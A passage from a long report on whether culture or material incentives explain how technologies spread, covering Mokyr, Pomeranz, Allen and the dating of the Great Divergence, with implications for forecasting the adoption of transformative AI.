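# Culture or incentives: what explains how technologies spread, and what that implies for forecasting transformative AI

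## What is to be explained, and what counts as culture or incentive

Economists call the spread of a technology from its inventors to other people, firms and countries its diffusion. The same technology often spreads at different speeds in different societies, and people use it differently. Chinese printers had movable type in the eleventh century, but most kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks for hundreds of years. European printers had it from the mid-fifteenth century, and within fifty years towns across the continent had presses.

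Historians and economists disagree about why technologies spread as they do. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017), gives most weight to what Europeans came to believe about knowledge and progress. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gives most weight to coal and the produce of the Americas, and the economic historian Robert Allen to the prices of labour and fuel. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic rivalry pushes societies toward the technologies that make them stronger, whatever their culture. Most of the evidence is about the past, but the answer matters for predicting how fast different countries will take up advanced AI and whether changing people's minds about AI would alter the pace.

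### Culture, institutions and incentives

Culture here means the beliefs, values and preferences that people learn from others and that affect what they do, which is close to Mokyr's definition. Institutions are the rules of a society, formal or informal, and the bodies that enforce them. Incentives are the gains and losses an actor faces from a choice, which depend partly on prices, resources, rules and rivals. For example, weavers' belief that a machine degrades their craft is part of their culture. If their guild bans the machine, the ban is an institution. The fine for violating the ban and the wages the machine would save are both incentives.

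In practice, culture and incentives are hard to separate. Suppose a town council forbids shops to open on Sundays because most residents think Sunday is for church and rest. The rule expresses a belief, but to a shopkeeper it is an incentive, because she would be fined for opening. Now suppose the council repeals the rule and she stays closed anyway, because she thinks a family needs one day together. That looks like culture. But she may have come to think so partly because Sunday sales would not have covered the wages at the time, and she might change her mind within months if a new railway station brought a crowd of visitors every weekend.

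The historical cases also mix culture and incentives. Pomeranz notes that as late as 1720, English officials penalised patent applications for inventions that would reduce the demand for labour. This practice was a rule and a deterrent to inventors, and it also expressed a view about what inventions are for. The economic historian Bishnupriya Gupta said in an interview, reposted by the economist Brad DeLong (2026) in *The Big Picture*, that she believes caste limited the spread of technology in India. Caste is both a set of beliefs about rank and a set of rules about who may do what work. The definitions of culture and institutions overlap too. *Did culture make some rich and others poor?*, a chapter summary for the book *How the World Became Rich*, follows anthropologists in treating culture as learned rules of behaviour, and most economists also describe institutions as rules.

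We can separate culture from incentives by asking whether two groups would still act differently if they faced the same prices, rules and rivals. Any remaining difference needs a cultural explanation. Trying to classify a practice as one or the other is often pointless. Past prices may have shaped the beliefs behind the remaining difference, but for a forecast over ten or twenty years, the origin of those beliefs matters less than whether people will give them up when prices change.

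### Four outcomes that people confuse

A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people explaining different things. There are at least four:

- invention, when someone first makes the technology work;
- adoption, the first use of it by a person, firm or country;
- intensity of use, or how widely and how much people use it after that;
- the uses they find for it, and the effects that follow.

Telephones show the difference between when a country adopts a technology and how intensively it uses it. Graphs of the number of telephone lines over time, relative to the size of the economy, have much the same shape across countries. The curve lies further to the right for countries where the telephone arrived later, and lower for those where people used it less. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both shifts for 25 major technologies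 of the last two centuries in 139 countries. On average, a technology arrived in a country 42 years after its invention, and non-Western countries then used it 47 percent as intensively as Western ones.

Over time, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Comin (2016) points out that spindles and steamships took a very long time to arrive anywhere, and longest outside the West, whereas mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years.

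The intensity gap by itself is not evidence for either culture or incentives, because distaste for a technology would produce the same low curve as a tax on it. Comin and Mestieri measure the gap after allowing for richer countries' higher demand for a technology. Their model represents it as the result of frictions such as taxes, rather than culture. The possible sources they mention include interest groups that block a technology, a shortage of roads for cars and trucks, and poor access to credit, and they take no position on which matters most.

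The main explanations also address different outcomes. Mokyr's is mostly about invention, specifically why Europeans kept producing new knowledge that they could apply to production. Allen's is about adoption, because a machine that replaces labour with fuel is profitable only where labour is expensive and fuel is cheap. It is also about invention to the extent that a machine already in use attracts people who improve it. Pomeranz's is mostly about effects, particularly why British industry led to sustained growth when it might have run short of land and fuel. Dafoe's competition argument covers adoption and, over a longer period, intensity of use, but only for technologies that add to a society's strength. Accounts of everyday culture, such as habits of work and obedience in factories, are mainly about how intensively people use a machine and how it affects their lives.

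Some of these explanations can be true together. Mokyr could be right about why anyone in Europe was building better steam engines, and Allen right about why the early ones stood at British coal mines. Pomeranz makes a similar point in his preface to the Princeton Classics edition of *The Great Divergence*. He writes that accounts based on European science contradict his own only if they also claim that Europeans could have innovated their way past any shortage of resources and that distinctively European science was indispensable to the first industrial technologies. He thinks nobody could test the first claim, and he doubts the second.

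### The Great Divergence

Most of the argument over culture and incentives has been about the Great Divergence, the gap in income and technology that had widened by the nineteenth century between Western Europe and the rest of the world, above all China. Average income in a group of Western countries and Japan was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread can account for about three-quarters of that increase. Technologies' late arrival outside the Western group was important in the nineteenth century, and their lighter use there was important in the twentieth. The gap has since narrowed in places. Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian at Oxford, says in the interview that DeLong reposted that it has basically vanished between Western European countries and Beijing or Shanghai.

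Scholars agree that a large income gap opened between China and Europe but disagree about when, partly because they compare different places. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) estimates that China's income per person in 1700 was 55 percent of the level in the Netherlands, then the richest country in Europe. But China had 138 million people and the Netherlands had 1.9 million. By the same estimates, incomes in China's richest region and Europe's richest country were still close until about 1700.

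In older histories, Europe had pulled ahead by 1500 or even 1300. Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the Yangzi Delta, the region around modern Shanghai, was level with Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. He has since revised the date of rough parity to around 1750, in a statement that Batson (2017) quotes at length in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, date the split to about 1700, when income in the Delta began a long decline and Britain's population and income per person began to grow together.

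Some scholars still favor a later or an earlier date. The sociologist Jack Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, defends 1800 because earlier growth in Britain and the Netherlands came in short bursts with long stagnation in between. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, answers that stagnation was itself an achievement, since in most of the world a burst of growth ended in a slump that wiped out the gains, whereas the British and Dutch mostly kept theirs and built on them. He puts British growth at only 0.19 percent a year per person between 1700 and the 1750s, but the population was growing too, and in earlier centuries that would have pushed incomes down. Peter Solar, in *China's GDP*, suspects that the high Chinese incomes estimated for the years around 1700 may not be real, in which case the split could date from the sixteenth century.

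In *How Well Did Facts Travel to Support Protracted Debate*, Deng and O'Brien (2017) argue that these numbers can hardly be trusted. They write that the imperial state never seriously tried to measure grain output or standardise its unit of land, and that wage records seldom show how many days anyone worked. Wage earners were also only 5 to 10 percent of the workforce as late as the 1890s. Broadberry, Guan and Li's estimate for China's richest region assumes that some region was always 75 percent ahead of the Chinese average, as the richest region was in the 1820s. A separate reconstruction for the Delta from local records gives broadly similar results, which lends the estimate some support. An eighteenth-century date seems most likely, with a wide margin of error.

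India fell behind Britain in the same period. Gupta and Broadberry measured day wages by the amount of grain they would buy, and found that British and Indian wages were nearly equal in 1600. By 1750 the Indian wage bought less than half as much grain as the British one. Most of the fall came before the East India Company took power in Bengal in 1757, although Gupta had expected to show that colonial rule caused it.

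The date of the income gap rules out some explanations. Pomeranz argues that the gap should have appeared centuries sooner if Confucianism had always been more hostile to material improvement than Christianity, or if only Europeans had ever had secure property. This is a good argument against treating culture as a fixed inheritance, but it is much weaker against Mokyr's account, in which European beliefs changed between about 1500 and 1700, just before incomes diverged.

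Pomeranz also separates two questions that the term "divergence" can refer to: when Europeans became richer than the Chinese, and when any economy began to grow quickly and without relapse. He thinks sustained growth began later, after 1800. Mokyr is also more interested in the second question, and prefers the term "Great Enrichment" because people in countries that fell behind also became far better off than their ancestors.

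### What each view predicts

If culture drives diffusion, change should be slow, because people learn their beliefs from parents, teachers and neighbours. Two societies with equal incomes should keep using the same technology differently for decades. If incentives drive it, behaviour should change soon after costs or rules change, and people who face the same costs should come to act alike. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth writes that the price of coal affects the profit on a machine at once, while Enlightenment ideas or a norm of trustworthiness work indirectly and usually over a long time.

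Medieval England has an example of the quicker kind. Edward III taxed wool exports to pay for his war with France, and the tax was above 40 percent of the price for much of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. In the second half of the fourteenth century, England went from exporting raw wool to exporting woollen cloth. Besides the tax, Broadberry and Zhai give other reasons for the change, including water-powered mills and a move to the countryside, where the urban guilds had no power. These were all changes in costs or rules that didn't require the English to think differently about cloth. By comparison, Mokyr describes Europeans losing their reverence for ancient authors over about two hundred years.

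How quickly behaviour changes is an imperfect test of whether culture or incentives explain it. Incentives alone can sustain differences for centuries. In the early 1800s a Chinese worker needed about two days to earn the year's taxes and a British worker 17 to 20. Gupta's explanation is that rulers of large empires kept taxes low to keep local elites on their side, which is a lasting incentive. Culture can also change quickly. Acemoglu and Robinson (2025), in *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, treat it as a set of traditions that people can combine in different ways when politics changes, so the same traditions may support quite different behaviour a generation later. If they are right, a sudden change in behaviour doesn't show that beliefs played no part.

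Cultural explanations also have a poor record of prediction. Voth recalls that Catholic Europe took off soon after Max Weber tied growth to Protestantism, and that East Asia boomed after people had decided Europeans were uniquely suited to modern technology. He also lists reasons why such claims are hard to test. Cultural traits come in bundles, so historians can find practically no society with strong nuclear families that isn't also individualistic. Neighbouring countries share much of their culture, so twenty European countries provide far fewer than twenty independent cases. The most informative evidence therefore comes from places where people with different beliefs faced the same costs, or where a cost or rule changed abruptly and someone recorded how long people took to change their behaviour.

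### Why forecasters of AI look to this history

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters study that period partly because the definition refers to it. They also look to history because chatbots and similar products have been in wide use only since late 2022, too recently to show a full diffusion curve like those of telephones or steamships. A third reason is that a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do covers only invention. Predicting their effects on wages, growth or military power also requires some view of who will adopt the systems, how much they will use them and what for.

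History is a much better guide to how technologies spread than to why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. As Voth observes, going first happens only once, so statistics can do little to settle why it was Britain, and any lesson about AI that depends on the answer will be shaky. There is more evidence on diffusion, including a respectable sample of 25 technologies in 139 countries. But the average lag of 42 years needs care, because it mixes spindles with mobile phones, and anyone with a phone and a connection can try a chatbot on the day of its release. Large differences between countries are more likely to appear in how intensively they use AI than in how soon they adopt it, and intensity of use is the measure on which rich and poor countries have been moving apart.

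## The cultural explanation: Mokyr and the market for ideas

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, separates two kinds of growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, economies grew mostly because trade expanded, property became safer or people put land and labour to better use. In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* (2017), a reply to reviewers of his book *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr calls this Smithian growth, after Adam Smith. Smithian growth is easy to reverse, and its gains shrink over time because a country that already has free trade and secure property has little more to gain from either. Growth from new knowledge, which he calls Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, can go on much longer. Mokyr therefore asks why Europeans after about 1500 began to accumulate knowledge they could use in production, and why they kept going when earlier bursts of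 invention elsewhere had died out.

### Knowing why and knowing how

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge of how nature works, such as the fact that air exerts pressure, and prescriptive knowledge of how to do or make something, such as a pump. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he describes a loop in which each kind adds to the other. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke invented the vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. Technology also helped science. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens without the blur and false colours of earlier ones, which let biologists see bacteria clearly.

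The loop can take a long time to produce anything useful. Mokyr's example is the germ theory of disease. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that small organisms cause infection, and in 1687 Giovanni Bonomo, who had seen tiny creatures through a microscope, argued that they passed some skin diseases from person to person. Bonomo was right about scabies but couldn't prove it, and most doctors still believed in bodily humours until the mid-nineteenth century. Mokyr calls knowledge "tight" when the evidence for it is hard to dispute. Germ theory became tight enough to transform medicine only in the last third of the nineteenth century.

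People also need the skill to build their ideas. Mokyr argues that Leonardo da Vinci's machines stayed on paper, and Blaise Pascal's calculating machine of 1642 never caught on, largely because craftsmen lacked the techniques and materials. He gives much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution to people who improved other people's inventions, and to workmen who could install and repair them. Watchmakers had no big breakthrough for a hundred years after the invention of the spiral-spring balance in the seventeenth century. Yet the real price of a watch fell by 1.3 percent a year between 1685 and 1810, or about 80 percent in all, because watchmakers divided the work more finely and got better with practice.

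This part of the theory bears most directly on diffusion, since a country can buy a machine without having anyone who can keep it running. In *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Mokyr says that by the mid-eighteenth century people across the Continent knew they needed an English engineer to run sophisticated equipment. Britain passed laws to stop its artisans from leaving but couldn't enforce them. Mokyr traces their skill to apprenticeship. An English boy could choose the master he liked best, whereas guilds controlled training in much of the Continent. That is a difference in rules, so culture is only part of the reason for Britain's lead, even in Mokyr's account.

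### The belief in progress

Someone has to want to connect science with production. The Romans had glass, and their upper class could read and presumably grew long-sighted with age. The philosopher Seneca noticed that a glass of water magnifies whatever is behind it, but no Roman made spectacles. Mokyr told Cowen that he has no good answer for this case. His general explanation is that educated Romans looked down on manual work, didn't talk to craftsmen, and had no idea of progress. Once Roman engineers had solved a problem, they stopped working on it, whereas later Europeans kept trying to make water mills more efficient.

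In Mokyr's view, Europeans had to come to believe that living people could know more than the ancients, and that scholars should use what they learn about nature to make life materially better. Many societies revered their founding thinkers, which limited what anyone could propose. Mokyr quotes a Jewish saying that if the earlier sages were like angels then we are men, and if they were like men then we are asses. In Europe this reverence weakened as explorers found that Ptolemy had put lands in the wrong places, and as the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star in a sky that Aristotle had thought unchanging.

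Experience gave people some reason to believe in progress. Between 1450 and 1550, Mokyr writes, Europeans sailed to every region of the world, learned to print, and improved their guns, metalworking and mines. If so, the belief in progress was partly a result of earlier technology, and culture isn't the first cause. Mokyr also writes that the belief may not have been sufficient for growth, but may have helped to overcome resistance to it. Overcoming resistance is probably the more important effect for the spread of technology, because people who expect change to be good are less likely to block a new machine.

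Mokyr credits much of the change in beliefs to cultural entrepreneurs, people who set out to change what many others believe. His main examples are Francis Bacon (1561–1626) and Isaac Newton (1642–1727). Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, argued that scholars should rely on observation and experiment, pool their results and work on practical problems. Newton explained the motions of the planets and of falling bodies with the same laws, which was the strongest evidence that modern scholars had overtaken the ancients.

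Mokyr's explanation of the modern economy depends less on a few remarkable men than it may seem to, because he thinks people always produce more new ideas than a society can take up. Listeners choose among these ideas, and they tend to favour ones that fit what they already believe, that most people hold, or that come from someone with prestige. China had unorthodox thinkers too, so Mokyr has to explain why Europeans took up Bacon's ideas when radical ideas elsewhere did not spread. He attributes the difference to the rewards and protections that European thinkers had.

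### The Republic of Letters

Mokyr uses the term "market for ideas" for the setting in which thinkers compete to persuade others. The sellers were scholars, and the buyers were mostly kings, nobles and universities, who offered salaries, protection and social standing to people with a reputation. Patrons could seldom judge mathematics themselves, so they relied on other scholars' opinions. By 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani was so well regarded that the kings of France and Poland both offered him posts, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany made him court mathematician to keep him. Some scholars also valued the recognition itself. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a prosperous draper who studied microscopic life, had his fellowship of the Royal Society in London engraved on his tombstone.

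The scholars who judged one another belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a network across Europe that communicated through correspondence and print. Its main rule was that credit for a discovery went to whoever announced it first. A scholar who kept a result secret got no reputation from it, so ambitious scholars published, and others could check and use their work. Ambitious scholars also gained by proving their elders wrong. Mokyr thinks this incentive did more to end Aristotle's authority than the new discoveries could have done alone.

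By this report's definitions, only part of this theory is cultural. The belief in progress is culture, but the rules about credit are an institution, and the posts and pensions are incentives. Mokyr accepts this mixture. His explanation is still cultural because the incentives applied to a small number of scholars and changed the rest of society by changing what people believed.

European scholars also had some protection from censorship, because Europe was divided into many states that were often at war. The Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but had no power to do so north of the Alps. A writer in trouble could publish or move abroad, and a famous one could expect a pension.

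Mokyr argues that Europe succeeded because it combined many governments with one scholarly community. Other historians had already credited its political fragmentation, but Voth points out that the Middle East and India were also fragmented for long periods. Educated Europeans read Latin and had studied the same classical authors, and most were Christians. A mathematician dismissed by the Duke of Florence could find work in Paris only if people there had read his books and thought well of them. Without a common scholarly culture, scholars in each small state would have had few readers, and exile would have meant obscurity. In China scholars had a large common audience but only one state, so a thinker whom the emperor's officials condemned had nowhere else to go. Fragmentation also did terrible harm, including the Thirty Years War, and Mokyr doesn't suggest that it was good for Europeans in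 general.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey agrees with Mokyr that ideas made the modern world rich, but gives institutions little role. Her *Bourgeois Equality: How Ideas, Not Capital or Institutions, Enriched the World* (2016) argues that no institution changed enough after 1500 to explain so large a rise in income. She credits the rise to people coming to respect merchants and inventors and leaving them free to try things. In a reply that year, Mokyr and the economic historian Avner Greif argued that institutions had changed more than McCloskey allows, and that innovators needed institutional support. On McCloskey's view, a society could become inventive mainly by changing its opinion of inventors, whereas on Mokyr's it would also need patrons who pay them and somewhere for them to go when the authorities object. The careers of people like Viviani are good evidence for Mokyr's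 view, at least for science.

### Clans and corporations

The Republic of Letters depended on people cooperating with strangers. In *Two Paths to Prosperity*, Greif, Mokyr and the economist Guido Tabellini trace that habit back to the Middle Ages. Around the year 800, Mokyr told Cowen, the difference between Europe and China wasn't very large. Over the following centuries, the Chinese increasingly organised themselves into clans, extended families that shared an ancestor. Clans ran schools, fed the poor and looked after widows. Most Europeans lived in nuclear families, which were too small to do these things, so they formed groups such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns with people they weren't related to. The book calls these groups corporations.

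*Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation* (Greif and Tabellini, 2010) explains how the two systems could grow apart. It compares two societies that are alike except that in one, people feel strong duties to relatives and few to anyone else, while in the other they feel weaker duties to everybody. People in either society can cooperate within a clan or with strangers in a city. A clan needs little policing because its members don't like to cheat their kin, but it can't grow very large. A city can do things on a larger scale, but has to pay for courts and guards. Where clan loyalty is common, clans work better and more people choose them. Their children grow up in clans and learn clan loyalty, which makes clans work better still. In the other society, people living in cities learn to deal fairly with strangers and respect formal rules, which helps the cities grow.

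The initial difference came from religion and politics. The Catholic Church broke up large kinship groups by forbidding marriage between relatives, in some places as distant as fifth cousins. Mokyr can't say whether church leaders were driven more by a horror of incest or by a desire to weaken rival organisations and inherit the property of people who died without heirs. In China, Confucian scholars taught that duties to kin were the basis of social order, and the state found clans useful. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Two Paths to Prosperity*, the founder of the Ming dynasty slaughtered his own bureaucracy and left village elders to settle disputes, in return for taxes and labour from their clans.

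Rulers then strengthened the organisations they relied on. Chinese officials encouraged clans to settle their own disputes, and Greif and Tabellini note that the state produced no commercial code until the late nineteenth century. Without impartial courts, trading with strangers stayed risky, which gave people another reason to deal with relatives. European kings used towns to collect taxes and provide ships, and gave them rights in exchange. Between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, the share of people living in large cities stayed at 3 to 4 percent in China, while in Europe it started lower and rose to about 10 percent.

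These habits affected technology in several ways. European universities chose their own subjects, while China's clan schools prepared boys for the imperial civil service examinations, which tested the Confucian classics. *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't*, another review, published by The Common Reader, reports the authors' view that this exam preparation produced many educated people whose training did not benefit technology. A European apprentice could learn from a master outside his family and carry new methods to the next town. Clans may also have slowed adoption, because a labour-saving device is harder to introduce when the workers it displaces are relatives.

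Mokyr objects to calling the Chinese system inferior. He told Cowen that the Chinese wanted stability and internal peace above all, and in many ways got them. This claim is hard to check, since few people in imperial China had any say in the matter, and the records of a stable autocracy may suggest a preference for stability even if most people didn't have one.

Greif and Tabellini cite a survey from 2005–8 as evidence that the values lasted. In it, 11 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted people they were meeting for the first time, compared with 26 to 49 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The gap is large and in the direction they expect. But one modern survey can't show that the difference is a thousand years old, and decades of war, revolution and political denunciation could also have made people wary of strangers.

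### Objections and replies

The book makes Mokyr's theory more vulnerable to Pomeranz's argument about dates. In Mokyr's earlier account, which began around 1500, beliefs changed shortly before incomes diverged. If the cultural split began in the Middle Ages, it is harder to explain why living standards in the richest parts of China may have matched those in Europe until about 1750. Cowen raised this objection with Mokyr, using 1700 or 1720 instead of 1750, and asked whether something that took so many centuries to have an effect could really be the relevant factor.

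Mokyr replied that he is sceptical of how historians measure living standards, and that technology is a better guide. He sees a technological gap opening between Europe and China at the time of the Renaissance. He said that someone went through Joseph Needham's volumes on Chinese science and technology and found almost no innovations after 1400. Some earlier achievements, such as the elaborate clocks of the eleventh century, had disappeared. By the First Opium War (1839–42) the British navy could easily defeat the Chinese empire, although he thinks the Chinese could still feed themselves about as well as before.

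Part of this reply is sound. Voth explains that in a farming economy, better techniques mostly lead to a larger population, and income per person soon falls back. So two societies with equal living standards could have very different technology. But by the same reasoning, China's enormous population is a sign of productive farming, and a list of inventions like Needham's may miss small improvements in how peasants grew rice. The clan system was also taking hold under the Song dynasty (960–1279), one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history, so clans can't have been an immediate obstacle to invention.

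Mokyr's earlier work answers Cowen better. In it, he wrote that the medieval roots of European science led to growth only in an environment that matured after 1500. On that reading, corporations were a precondition for growth, and the events of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were its main causes. This is more plausible than a thousand-year progression to the steam engine, but it also means the clan and the corporation explain less than the book's title suggests.

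The link between scientists and industry is also open to doubt. The standard example of this link is the Lunar Society of Birmingham, where manufacturers such as Matthew Boulton met scientists and engineers, including his partner James Watt. Voth reports that close study of the archives doesn't support all of Mokyr's arguments. Most local businessmen enjoyed science as entertainment, and Boulton and Watt look highly unusual. Many practical advances also came before anyone understood them.

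Mokyr replies that industry borrowed scientists' methods more than their theories. Engineers learned to measure accurately, vary one thing at a time and repeat trials. Even men with little schooling, such as the railway engineer George Stephenson, consulted people who had more. This is reasonable, but Voth warns that if "science" covers every practical attempt to improve a technique, the claim that science caused industrial progress becomes true by definition. Economists have tested parts of Mokyr's theory statistically, but the claim that Britain had closer ties between scholars and craftsmen than its neighbours still rests largely on examples.

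For forecasting, the most damaging objection is a failed prediction. Cowen recalled that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in his 1990s book *Trust* that large corporations would be very hard to establish in China because the Chinese, unlike the Japanese, didn't trust one another enough. A few decades later, China has many very large companies. Cowen asked why anyone should expect culture to persist if things can change so quickly.

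Mokyr conceded that scholars disagree about how persistent culture is. Mao's government tried to replace the clans with party officials, he said, and didn't entirely succeed. He thinks a society can change its organisations more easily than its people's state of mind. European governments abolished the guilds, but people kept the values that come from growing up in a nuclear family. He also said that the Chinese have adopted many European ideas since Mao's death, including intellectual property, which was alien to Chinese thinking until 30 or 40 years ago. Chinese patents, he said, have risen sharply since then.

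Fukuyama's forecast still failed. The survey that Greif and Tabellini cite suggests that trust in strangers was still low in China in the 2000s, when large firms were already growing. If so, low trust didn't have the effect he predicted. Founders may have found substitutes for trust, such as relatives in key posts, foreign investors or state backing. Fukuyama could have been right about Chinese values but wrong to assume that large firms need a trusting population. The patents are also weak evidence of slow cultural change, since firms can start filing them as soon as a government rewards it.

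Mokyr makes a similar prediction in Barbara Orlando's interview *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths*. He says hierarchical systems can mobilise resources and make incremental improvements but struggle to produce radical innovation, because officials favour what is useful to them. He says this limited imperial China and could limit China again. He may be right, but his argument has the same form as Fukuyama's. It is also about invention, and a country that invents little can still adopt foreign technology quickly and use it heavily.

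### Mokyr on AI

Mokyr has spoken about AI mostly as a tool for research. In his Nobel lecture he calls it a fabulous research assistant, citing uses such as GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. He compares AI to the telescope and the microscope, which also helped scientists make discoveries that led to further technology. This is part of his answer to economists such as Robert Gordon, who think inventors have already picked most of the low-hanging fruit. In the published text, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr replies that advances in science provide ladders to reach the higher fruit, which may also be better.

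The comparison fits Mokyr's theory well as long as people propose the hypotheses and design the experiments, as they did when they used microscopes. If AI systems do much of that work, the rewards that motivated Viviani and van Leeuwenhoek will matter less for the pace of discovery, and the history of European scholars will be a poorer guide to it.

He is much more worried about institutions. In an October 2025 radio interview, Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, he said he didn't think any of the pessimistic predictions about AI would come true, and wished he could say the same about institutions and politics. Past technological changes were slow enough for labour relations and the organisation of work to adjust. If change is very quick, institutions fall behind, and new technology gives more power to people who are likely to abuse it.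 In the Nobel lecture he compares this to evolution, in which species can adapt to gradual environmental change but sudden change may cause mass extinction.

The lecture also lists what innovators need: rewards for original people, an open market for ideas, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. Mokyr thinks the rewards are better than ever, but he fears that populism, economic nationalism and hostility to immigrants will damage the other conditions. He thinks rivalry between countries helps science, as when the Soviet satellite Sputnik spurred American research, but he calls this a knife-edge because such rivalry also led to war in August 1914.

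Mokyr's optimism about AI is hard to reconcile with his pessimism about politics. If people use AI to abuse power because no institution can stop them, some of the pessimistic predictions about AI will have come true. He also doesn't say how fast is too fast, so his warning gives forecasters a direction to watch but no date or threshold. They also can't infer from it whether adoption will be quick, because slow institutions could have either effect. They could delay the use of AI, for instance if hospitals must wait for new rules on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, or let it spread with few limits if existing rules don't cover it. Mokyr is mainly warning about the second case.

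## The material and institutional explanation: coal, colonies, wages and rules

Pomeranz and Allen think the beliefs Mokyr describes would have made little difference without material advantages. For Pomeranz these were coal and American land, and for Allen they were high wages and cheap fuel. The economists Douglass North, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson emphasise rules that limited what rulers could seize or forbid. All of these are incentives in a broad sense, but a country can have some without the others, such as good laws but wages too low for machines to be profitable.

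### Pomeranz: why England didn't become another Yangzi Delta

Historians have long asked why the Yangzi Delta did not become another England. In *East Asia, Europe, and the Industrial Revolution*, Pomeranz thinks it is just as useful to ask why England did not become another Yangzi Delta, which was prosperous for its time, full of markets and workshops, and short of land.

The two regions were alike in several ways. Around 1750 the Delta's 31 million people made about 14.5 pounds of cotton cloth and 2 pounds of silk each, while the United Kingdom in 1800 made 12.9 pounds of cotton, linen and woollen cloth per person. Rural life expectancy in China was between 35 and 40, about the same as in England. Farm labourers in the Delta and the English rural poor both spent just over half their earnings on grain. Some of this evidence is rough, because the Delta sold an unknown share of its cloth elsewhere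 and Pomeranz had to estimate much of Chinese consumption from acreage and typical yields. If incomes diverged around 1700, as later estimates suggest, the Delta was already poorer by the time of these comparisons, though still far above bare subsistence.

Both regions depended on land for food, fibre, fuel and timber. Trade and handicrafts let more people earn a living, so the population grew and land became scarcer. Farmers could get more from each acre by spreading more manure or gathering crop residues, but this took a lot of labour. Danish farmers did so and prospered, yet Denmark's handicraft industries hardly grew until after 1850. Pomeranz thinks England would probably have developed the same way without coal and the Americas, though he doesn't claim it would have starved.

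Coal relieved the fuel shortage. In *The Great Divergence*, Pomeranz explains that China's largest deposits were in the northwest, a long way overland from the Delta, whereas many English mines were near water transport and skilled metalworkers. English mines also tended to flood. Early steam engines were so bulky, dangerous and wasteful that few people would have wanted one elsewhere, but mine owners needed to pump out water and had fuel on site. The northern Chinese mines were mostly dry, so their owners had less need for pumps.

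The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1815 England would have needed 15 million acres of woodland to match its yearly energy from coal. Pomeranz accepts that the English would never have burned that much wood, because without coal they would have made less iron, bought more clothes and been colder. But the wood supply would have limited iron production. Trees covered only 5 to 10 percent of Britain by the end of the eighteenth century. Even if ironmasters had used all of them, they could have made at most 175,000 tons of iron a year with charcoal, but they actually made 400,000 tons in 1820.

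Imports from the Americas had the same effect as extra farmland, which Pomeranz calls "ghost acres". He estimates how much British land it would have taken to produce a substitute for each import:

- Replacing the calories in the sugar that Britain consumed in 1801 would have taken 850,000 to 1.2 million acres of good wheat land.
- Replacing American cotton with wool would have taken 9 million acres in 1815 and over 23 million in 1830, because sheep need so much pasture. Britain's crop and pasture land came to about 18 million acres in total.
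- North American timber saved perhaps another million acres by the 1820s, on the figures in his book.

Pomeranz doubts that ordinary trade would have supplied so much. The Delta bought rice and timber from the Chinese interior, but as the interior's population grew, people there made more of their own cloth and had less to sell. Caribbean planters bought enslaved Africans, whom European traders had paid for mostly with manufactured goods, and forced them to grow crops for export. The plantations had to import cheap cloth and grain for their enslaved workers. Coercion therefore gave Britain a growing supplier of raw materials that kept buying manufactured goods.

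The ghost acres explain how industrialisation could continue better than they explain why it began. British mills used so much American cotton because machines had already made spinning cheap. Without the machines, Britain would not have needed that much cotton, or the 23 million acres of sheep pasture required to replace it with wool. Spain and Portugal also held vast American territories for centuries without industrialising. People can often find substitutes for a scarce material, such as linen for cotton.

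Pomeranz answers the point about substitutes by arguing that if Martians took away all our fossil fuels, the damage would be far greater than fuel producers' small share of world output. This is persuasive for coal, since nobody in 1820 had another way to make that much iron, but less persuasive for cotton, since people could have used other fibres or worn less cotton.

### Allen: machines that pay only where labour is dear

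Allen tries to explain why people in England bought machines. His main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the first in about 1764. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788 (Allen 2007, *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*). France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support.

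The French knew of the jenny by 1771, when John Holker, an English exile who was the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get one. Holker then had it copied in Normandy. Allen thinks French spinners were right not to buy it, whereas the historian David Landes blamed poor French entrepreneurship for failures to adopt British machines.

A spinning wheel cost about a shilling and a jenny with 24 spindles about 70. In Allen's central case, a woman spinning part-time at home did the equivalent of 100 full days a year. The jenny tripled what she could spin in an hour, so she could do the same work in 33 days and save 67. Repairs cost a tenth of the machine's price each year, and the machine lasted ten years. The rate of return is the value of *r* that makes the price equal to the discounted savings:

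price = sum over years *t* = 1 to 10 of (daily wage × days saved − repairs) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

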